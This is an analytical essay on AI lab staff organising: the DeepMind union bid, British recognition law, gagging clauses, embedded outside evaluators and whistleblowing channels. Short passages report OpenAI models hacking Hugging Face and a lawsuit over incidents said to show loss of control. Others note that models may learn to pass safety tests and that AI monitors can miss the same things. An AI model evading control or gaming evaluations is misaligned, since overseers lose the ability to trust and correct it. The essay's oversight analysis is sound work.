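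In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleagues had been saying much the same in private group chats, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Staff at several companies then urged their executives to pause development, and some current safety researchers spoke publicly about the danger. By the end of the week Amodei had published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed him.

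It is hard to say how much of this the staff caused, because Altman had already suggested in July that the industry might have to pace itself. Company leaders do have reason to listen to their staff, though. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (2026) that they fear losing people they can't easily replace, and Coxon's departure showed how much attention one resignation could attract.

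The companies had strong reasons not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese developers were competing with them, and some executives feared that an agreement to pause would break antitrust law. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, which left it free to continue if they didn't slow down.

The same week, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that people considering resigning also ask how they could use their leverage by staying.

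## The campaign for a recognised union at Google DeepMind

An employer can ignore a petition or an open letter. Since May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London office have been trying to get a union that Google would be legally obliged to negotiate with. If they succeed, Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, would be the first leading AI developer with a recognised union. Most of the campaigners want a say over military work, but the law would oblige Google to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays.

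### The Pentagon agreement and the request for recognition

The campaign for a union at Google UK began over jobs and pay. By August 2024 two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), were collecting signatures for recognition across the company. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cited the layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and worries about pay, appraisals and disciplinary procedures. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an application by the same unions concerning Google UK, which evidently didn't succeed, since the company still had no recognised union the following May.

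DeepMind's staff organised for a different reason, Google's military work. Their push began when Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees had signed the letter against classified work, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the open signatories included directors and vice-presidents.

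Some staff had tried to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had campaigned against Google's sales of cloud services to agencies in the US Department of Homeland Security, as he recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He then spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. Fortune (2026) quotes his complaint that Google had accepted it couldn't veto how the Pentagon used its models. Turner later resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a Google director, who said in June that nobody was debating the deal within the company, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026).

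On 5 May the CWU and Unite asked Google to recognise them jointly at DeepMind. The CWU said that 98 per cent of its members there had backed the move in a vote. But Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. Union members would be expected to support recognition, and the percentage does not show how many members there were.

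Union members' support for recognition may be a poor guide to what other staff want. Staff at Rockstar Games, another British technology employer, voted on recognition in November 2026, for example. Hundreds voted in favour, but they lost by 75.3 to 24.7 per cent on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

### Six months of talks

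Google had ten working days to answer the unions' request. On 19 May it refused to recognise them voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*). The refusal became public the next day. Google's refusal opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend by agreement (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). Without an extension, that period would have ended in mid-June.

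The unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that Google had sent human resources and labour relations staff who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesman, Tom Hewett, said the company had acted in good faith from the start and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't.

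Both accounts could be accurate. The unions' formal request was about pay, hours and holidays, and human resources staff are the obvious people to discuss those. But those staff couldn't cancel a Pentagon contract, so the meetings were likely to frustrate anyone who had joined the union because of such a contract.

By early December nobody had reported that the committee had accepted the application or ordered a ballot. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that the London staff would vote soon, but she cited no decision by the committee. In November the organisers had told colleagues only that they expected a ballot in the coming months.

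Reports also differ on how many people the union would represent. Steinhorn gives 1,200, which she treats as the size of the London office. WIRED, which saw the application, reported about 1,000 people in product-focused roles. The lower figure is probably closer to the size of the proposed bargaining unit, though the committee may have to decide who belongs in it. It is unclear whether "product-focused" would include the researchers who test models for dangerous abilities. Researchers outside the unit could still join the union, but it would have no legal right to bargain for them.

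### How a British union wins recognition

When an employer refuses a union's request for recognition, the union can apply to the committee if it has a certificate of independence and its members make up at least 10 per cent of the proposed bargaining unit. Clarkslegal's *Trade Union Law Changes from April 2026* sets out the changes that made the rest of the process easier, but the government kept the 10 per cent rule for the time being. In a unit of 1,000 at DeepMind, the union would need about 100 members.

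Before 6 April 2026, the unions would also have needed evidence, such as a petition, that most of the unit was likely to favour recognition. The government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that they no longer need it. WIRED reported that the unions were asking the committee to confirm they had enough support for a ballot, but the new rules require only modest support for this.

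If the committee accepts an application, it makes sure there is an agreed or suitable bargaining unit. It can then recognise the union without a ballot, generally where most workers in the unit are already members, or hold a ballot. Mondaq's *Simplification of the trade union recognition process* describes both routes.

A union now wins a ballot if more people vote for it than against it. Previously, at least 40 per cent of the whole unit also had to vote in favour. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half of the 1,200 staff would vote. If 601 did, 301 votes would be enough to win, whereas the old rule would have required 480. Recognition would have the same legal force with 301 votes as with 900, but Google would have less reason to fear a strike, knowing that three-quarters of the office hadn't voted for the union.

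The law has also made it easier for unions to reach staff. Since October 2026 a union has been able to ask an employer for access to its workers, in person or digitally. If the employer doesn't respond, the union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee to order access, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The union may use this access to recruit, organise and bargain, but not to organise industrial action. Employers with fewer than 21 workers are exempt.

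Prospect, a union that isn't part of the DeepMind application, announced an access agreement with Google on 2 November, days after the rules took effect. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reports that the agreement covers Google's staff across the UK. It lets Prospect speak to them but doesn't oblige Google to bargain with the union. This access matters for safety concerns because a union can tell workers about their rights and hear from them long before it wins a ballot.

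Stronger rules against improper pressure on voters were also due to take effect on 30 October, according to Littler's *UK trade union roundup*. They would apply to both sides in any DeepMind ballot.

### What Google would not have to negotiate

The organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI. They also want it to restore its old limits on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists these demands. In ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine*, a DeepMind employee says the organisers also want assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

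None of these demands concerns pay, hours or holidays. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, Google argues that the law limits the union to those subjects. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* also reports that business strategy and corporate governance are out of scope.

Google is right about what the law would compel it to discuss, and the unions have never hidden this. In its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite asked staff to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays", and its list of common questions about the campaign included whether that was too limiting. But in an email to staff on 12 November, the organisers also promised "a say in how AI is developed and deployed", and someone who votes for the union because of that promise could be disappointed.

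If Google and the unions can't agree on how to bargain, the committee can impose a procedure, but it can't make Google accept a particular demand, even on pay.

Recognition would bring some rights beyond bargaining. Unite tells Google staff that a recognised union can consult the company on health and safety and on redundancies, and raise other matters of collective interest. The union could also appoint safety representatives. They could demand to inspect workplace hazards, such as a badly wired server room, but not a model that might harm the public.

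There is a reasonable case for keeping the compulsory bargaining subjects narrow. Staff might want a union for better pay and still support Google's work with the Pentagon, so a vote for recognition wouldn't show that they opposed it. Many people would also object to about 1,000 employees in London having a legal right to bargain over what an American company sells to an elected government. These arguments are weaker against an individual right to refuse work, because Google could still take a contract and give the work to someone else.

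### How a voluntary agreement could go further

The law that lets the committee order recognition sets pay, hours and holidays as the minimum subjects for bargaining. The employer and union can agree to add others, before or after the committee's decision. Google could therefore let the committee decide on recognition and still choose to bargain about ethics.

In Britain, an agreement between a union and an employer is legally binding only if it is in writing and states that it is legally binding. Even if it isn't, a term from it can become part of each worker's contract, and the worker can then enforce that term. The table shows how this might work for the DeepMind demands.

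| Demand | Possible form | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse work on moral grounds | A term in each employee's contract | The employee |
| Restored limits on weapons and surveillance | A clause in the agreement with the unions | The unions, if the agreement is legally binding |
| Independent ethics body | A clause setting out its members and powers | The unions, if the agreement is legally binding |
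| Assurances about redundancies | A clause or a contract term | The unions or the employee, depending on the form |
| End to Israeli and American military use | A decision by Google about its customers | Probably nobody, unless Google also promised it to the unions |

A right to refuse would be the easiest to write, though it would need a definition of moral grounds and a way to settle disputes. An ethics body would need more detailed terms, because it would add little to Google's own reviews if it couldn't read the contracts or if the company could ignore its advice without giving reasons.

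The Rockstar case shows that a British technology company may accept a wider agenda. Under terms that followed four months of talks, a yes vote by staff would have let the union bargain over overtime, bonuses and pensions as well as pay and leave, and the company would have had to consult workers about introducing AI. But it is far easier for a games studio to consult workers about AI than for a company to give them a veto over defence contracts.

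Google would need a reason to agree to the campaign's demands. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn's sources said the company worries so much about losing them that it hasn't made layoffs for years. But staff told Fortune that layoffs across the industry and spending on AI had weakened their leverage since the Project Maven protests of 2018. One researcher hoped that a union could restore some of it and win a seat in ethics reviews, or even on Alphabet's board.

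Staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini. Withholding work can breach an employment contract, and people who do it without the union's authority can lose their protection from unfair dismissal. The union could organise a lawful ballot, but only for a dispute mainly about matters such as working conditions.

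It is unclear whether a demand over military work would meet that condition. In 1977 BBC staff threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa because they opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this wasn't a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. A judge in a later case doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an industrial one in this way, and Parliament narrowed the law in 1982. DeepMind's unions would still face less legal risk striking for a right to refuse work than for an end to the Pentagon contract.

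### The lifetime ban on criticism

In September 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, formally complained to Google about a clause in a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. The clause barred him for life from criticising the company, and he said it contained no exception for legally protected disclosures. Kirsch said nothing changed after he complained. He left in early October because of Google's military work.

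On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over the same issue. She said the ban meant she wasn't supposed to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Kirsch published the wording of his clause the same day. Current staff then checked their contracts, and some found the clause there too. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging system, according to International Business Times UK.

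An executive told staff on 30 October that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against staff who leave, and on 3 November a spokesperson confirmed the change for new staff. Steinhorn has since reported that Google is looking to amend existing contracts too, but Google hasn't announced this.

Section 43J already voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure, but the clause could still deter workers who didn't know that or didn't want a legal dispute with Google.

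Google responded within nine days of the BBC interview, whereas Kirsch's formal complaint had apparently achieved nothing in a month. Two people who had already resigned did most of the work, and staff needed only a messaging system to compare contracts. However, Liguori had been active in the union campaign before she left, which may have helped her find colleagues who shared her concerns. Google also knew that the unions might soon ask for a ballot, and Steinhorn's sources thought the bad publicity had made managers more cautious with the organisers. These influences are plausible, but nothing shows that Google acted because of the union.

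The resignations of Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori seem to have persuaded Google to give up the clause, but they did not end the Pentagon agreement. Google had little to lose by giving up the clause, which was embarrassing and of doubtful legal force. If it had left the agreement, it would have lost a customer and perhaps its standing with the US government.

A union could have found the lifetime ban on criticism sooner. Members often ask their union to check a contract, and a union lawyer who saw the ban in one DeepMind contract could have warned everyone else. The union also remains after its members resign, so it could keep asking Google to amend the existing contracts. But Google wouldn't have to bargain over the ban, because it isn't about pay, hours or holidays.

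Workers who act alone can also put their jobs at risk. One DeepMind engineer handed out leaflets in the London offices about Google's work for the Israeli government and urged colleagues to unionise. He alleges in a tribunal claim that Google then dismissed him unfairly, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. Google concluded that he had resigned, and it disputes his account.

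### Objecting to a use and reporting a danger

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles. It says staff can take concerns to senior leaders through dedicated internal channels, and that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It also says that AI shouldn't run autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Liguori told Bloomberg in the spring that managers had responded to staff worries by asking them to trust the leadership. After resigning, she said that DeepMind's military contracts didn't require the human oversight needed when AI helps select targets.

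Most of the campaign concerns a decision that Google's leaders made knowingly, so a channel that only delivered staff's objections to the chief executive would achieve nothing. But a tester who finds that a model helps people make weapons or hides its behaviour from the company may know something that the leaders don't. No public account of the campaign describes the unions passing on such a warning.

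The two kinds of concern can overlap. For example, whether a contract requires a person to approve each strike is a factual question, and the answer could affect who is killed. Google and Liguori seem to disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate, and outsiders can't check because the work is classified. An ethics body with access to the contracts could check, but it would need security clearances that Google can't grant on its own.

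The dispute over the lifetime ban has more to do with reporting danger. The employees who spoke to The Washington Post wanted to warn the public about the effects of AI in general, not only about weapons. According to NDTV, one said that people often learned of "the harms and potential harms" only when insiders spoke out.

The organisers hope that British staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their campaign. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI workers worry more about AI threatening humanity's survival than about military contracts, and that this concern might be enough to start a union movement in the US. The employee also said some Anthropic staff were interested in organising, partly because they feared that changes in how the company is run would concentrate power.

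## Whether the advantages carry over to AI research

No leading AI developer has a recognised union, so nobody can compare developers with and without one, as Morantz compared coal mines. One can still ask whether AI companies have the conditions that helped in older industries. The miners' union had most of them. Its members could see the hazards and would be hurt by them, the law set standards for judging danger, a regulator accepted reports, and a contract covered safety. Airline pilots had the further advantage of being hard to replace.

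### Dangers that only insiders can see

AI staff can see test results, logs of what a model did in training, and how much time managers allowed for checks, information that outsiders mostly can't see. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in November 2026 that outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI is progressing because most research happens inside the leading companies.

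Knowledge is also divided among staff. The people who train a model may not know what the testers found, and the testers may not know why the release date moved. A union should be good at putting together scattered and ambiguous signs, so this is the best argument that the advantages carry over. Secrecy strengthens the argument, since a failed test may leave no trace outside the company. But it also makes the union's work harder, because a union official who doesn't work there usually has no right to see the evidence.

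A worker can also see something odd without knowing whether it is dangerous. American law sets the minimum share of incombustible material in mine dust, so a laboratory can determine whether a sample fails. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. There is no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on a test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that test.

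Companies set their own standards and can change them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without publishing the detailed warning signs for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a later version of its policy had replaced the promise.

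Even well-informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A union representative would have little hope of settling that kind of question, but could much more easily establish whether the company ran a test it had promised to run.

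### Regulators and contracts

AI staff in California have a regulator to report to, the attorney general, and SB 53 protects some of those who report. That office is willing to act. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. But the suit came after the incidents, and California has no equivalent of the NRC's on-site inspectors.

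A union contract that covers safety is a more distant prospect for AI researchers. Steinhorn notes that only 3.7 per cent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10 per cent of other workers. Hollywood's writers and actors won rules on how studios use AI by going on strike, and IPS Journal presents them as a model for technology workers. But they were defending their own scripts, voices and likenesses, which are more usual subjects for a contract than the safety of the public.

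### What the staff want

When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the victim was another company. Most of the harm from AI would also fall on outsiders, so AI staff are in a position like that of Boeing's engineers, not miners. The exception is a catastrophe that kills everybody. An employee who expects one has as much to lose as any miner, but may think that stopping one release at one company would hardly reduce the risk.

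Company shares, by contrast, give employees a financial reason to avoid delaying a release. An employee with $3 million in company stock loses $30,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 1 per cent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, a condition that most staff representatives at an AI developer would not meet.

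People who worry about AI safety have argued for some years over whether to encourage a union of AI workers. Supporters say that its members would be hard to replace, and that a union with members at several developers could slow them all down at once, when no company wants to slow down alone. They add that a union could lobby for regulation without needing to protect profits.

The main objection is that AI workers may be no more cautious than their bosses. Even slightly more cautious workers might do harm. Suppose managers would release a model with a 3 per cent chance of causing a serious incident, staff would accept 2 per cent, and legislators want a limit of 1 per cent. A union that bargains with management makes the company safer, but if it uses its members' money and reputation to lobby against the legal limit, the public may face a 2 per cent risk instead of 1 per cent.

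Supporters reply that having to bargain with staff before acting makes a company more cautious, even if the staff are no more cautious than managers. This argument works if the union can only block decisions, but not when staff push for action, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they demanded their chief executive's return.

It is hard to establish how cautious AI staff are. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, many of them academics. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. A union drawn from a similar population would be divided over the risks it was meant to speak about. The July 2026 letter on pacing AI, signed by 1,224 people, is evidence that worry is common inside the companies. It doesn't show how common,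 since others may have agreed but been afraid to sign.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees when it concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job, and so posed very little risk from automating research. With so few people surveyed, three or four different answers could have changed the result.

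That survey doesn't measure whether staff would report a danger. Boeing's yearly survey of its FAA delegates, which asks about interference, and the interviews at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant come closer. Someone other than the employer would have to run a similar survey at an AI developer, or the most frightened staff would be the least likely to answer.

### Leverage when AI does more of the research

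Organisers at DeepMind told Steinhorn that now is the time to unionise, before companies can claim that AI will replace researchers too. They have bargaining power for now, because the technology changes so fast that a replacement's knowledge might be out of date by the time they finish training. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October, said that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all need continuous maintenance and that their makers couldn't withstand a strike.

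In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

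A speed-up from AI doesn't by itself weaken the staff's leverage, which depends on how much AI can do without them. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 units of work a year alone and 200 with AI. If AI could produce only 20 units without them, the company would lose 180 units in a strike, compared with 100 before it had AI. If AI could produce 150 without them, the company would lose only 50.

Anthropic looks closer to the first case. Its staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through work AI does alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If so, the staff's leverage may be near its peak, and a union that needs years to train its representatives, as the miners' union did, could be ready only after that leverage is gone.

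Automation may also leave fewer people able to notice a problem. Suppose ten researchers each used to read a tenth of a model's test transcripts, and one researcher now reads an AI summary of them all. The AI may well catch things that bored humans would skip. But even ten copies of one model would tend to miss the same things, and the calculation about the knocking pump assumed independent observers. There are also nine fewer people who might mention something strange to a colleague, a representative or an inspector.

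Three outside researchers ran into this when they investigated the Hugging Face hack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

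Reporting channels may also need to get faster. SB 53 requires monthly updates, and if development moves twice as fast as before, what used to take two months will happen between updates.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. This channel doesn't require a union or a ballot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can, among other things, speak directly to employees, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

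Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had company laptops, desks and access to internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
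|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can criticise in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports, after any redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one large training run | Its findings, after any redactions of confidential information |
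| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Staff at Anthropic can take a concern to METR fairly easily. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

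Confidentially warning an outside assessor is much harder at OpenAI. If an employee whom the company hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Most of the workforce therefore can't warn Apollo in confidence. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal messaging system.

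OpenAI points out that no standards for this work exist yet, says it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and lets them ask to speak to more people. But it had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees will now think carefully before talking to an assessor.

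Both companies choose who evaluates them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though the company admits that pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, only free use of the company's models. Even so, if we ask Lord Denning's question about what an employer could withdraw, the answer here is the laptops, the desks and the data.

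Still, the terms have improved quickly. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it could publish an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the removals made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped other developers speed up.

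An evaluator can examine evidence that a union official would never see, but it doesn't represent the person who brought the concern and can't defend her if her manager finds out.

### A test cut short

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests whether a new model can break into a simulated company network. In its published safety framework, the developer promises 200 attempts. Her team stops after 60, all of them failures, because the developer has moved the release up to next week. The draft safety report records only that the model never succeeded.

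If the model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no success is 30 per cent in 60 attempts, but less than 2 per cent in 200. The shortened test could easily miss an ability that would almost certainly let a criminal get in within 200 attempts. The Financial Times reported this kind of pressure at OpenAI in April 2025, saying staff didn't have enough time to complete tests properly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

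Her manager can fix the problem most easily, by running the other 140 attempts. He may also know something she doesn't, such as that the model failed a harder test so badly that this one became pointless. But if he ordered the cut, he is judging his own decision, and he has a launch date to meet.

She can use the company hotline to report the concern without going through him. Under a policy like OpenAI's, she is more likely to get a formal investigation if she reports the missing 140 attempts as a deliberate breach of the framework than if she says the model seems dangerous. She might wait 30 days for an update, and by then the model would have been out for three weeks.

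California's attorney general could do more but would act more slowly. The employee's job is to test for catastrophic risks, so SB 53 probably covers her, and she can report that the company broke its safety framework without having to show that the model could cause a catastrophe. The attorney general could demand an explanation and seek a penalty, especially if the company publishes a misleading safety report. But he would need a court order to stop the release, and few judges would grant one within a week over 140 missing test runs.

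An embedded evaluator could find out fastest whether she is right. At Anthropic, she could go to the METR team, which could compare the test plan with the logs the same afternoon. METR could then raise the gap with senior staff and later publish it, but couldn't order anyone to finish the test. At OpenAI, she might find nobody suitable to tell. Her concern is that the company broke a safety commitment, and Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether it keeps them.

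If a tester whose work was cut short had a union representative, the representative could ask testers in other teams whether the same had happened to them. One shortened test may be a sensible exception, but five in a month would suggest that managers are routinely cutting tests short to meet launch dates. The representative could report that pattern to management without naming anyone, and could help the tester if her next performance review went badly. However, the union couldn't inspect the logs, and it would need a contract clause to let her refuse to sign off the result.

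Her best course would probably be to tell her manager in writing and then, if he did nothing within a day or two, go to both the evaluator and the representative. The evaluator could confirm the facts before the launch, and the representative could find out how widespread the practice was. She could go to the attorney general if those steps failed.

### A joint committee at an AI developer

A joint committee like the airlines' would handle a report of a shortened test well, because the problem is a single event with an obvious remedy. It would be poorly suited to judging arguments about whether a model is safe to release, and Boeing's reluctance to share engineers' reports with the FAA suggests that companies would resist handing those arguments over.

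An AI company's ethics board might offer a similar channel without a union. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that a board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. For example, if an engineer found a severe flaw and their research lead threatened to fire them for mentioning it, the board could take the case to the company's directors. Schuett and colleagues add that this works only if staff trust the board, and that it could easily make things worse.

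The record of ethics and advisory boards set up by companies isn't encouraging. Google announced an AI advisory council and shut it a week later, after protests about some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them. A committee at an AI developer would need its status guaranteed by law or by a binding agreement with a union, so that the company couldn't remove it by itself.

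It would also need a different bargain from the airlines', which relies on the FAA's promise not to act. A researcher who botches a test has usually broken no law, so a regulator would have no penalty to waive, and the company would instead have to promise not to discipline her. The staff representative on the committee would need access to test records and should preferably own no shares in the company. The committee would have to meet within days, because after a week's wait like the one at El Paso, the model might already have been released.

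The regulator's seat is the hardest to fill. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has relevant expertise from testing models under voluntary agreements, but it can't order a company to delay a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticizes the government's testing. The European Union's AI Office can demand information and impose fines, but only under European law. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, but staff and managers would be unlikely to speak freely in front of a prosecutor, especially at OpenAI, which he is suing.

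For now an embedded evaluator such as METR would probably do the job best, because it has the technical skill and, at Anthropic, the access. Unlike the FAA's member, it would have no authority to decide a case when the other two members disagreed, so those cases would have to go to the attorney general. A legislature could strengthen the arrangement by paying the evaluator from a levy on developers and forbidding them to dismiss it. Committees at several developers could then pool their reports, as airlines do, and find out whether tests were being shortened at one company or across the industry.
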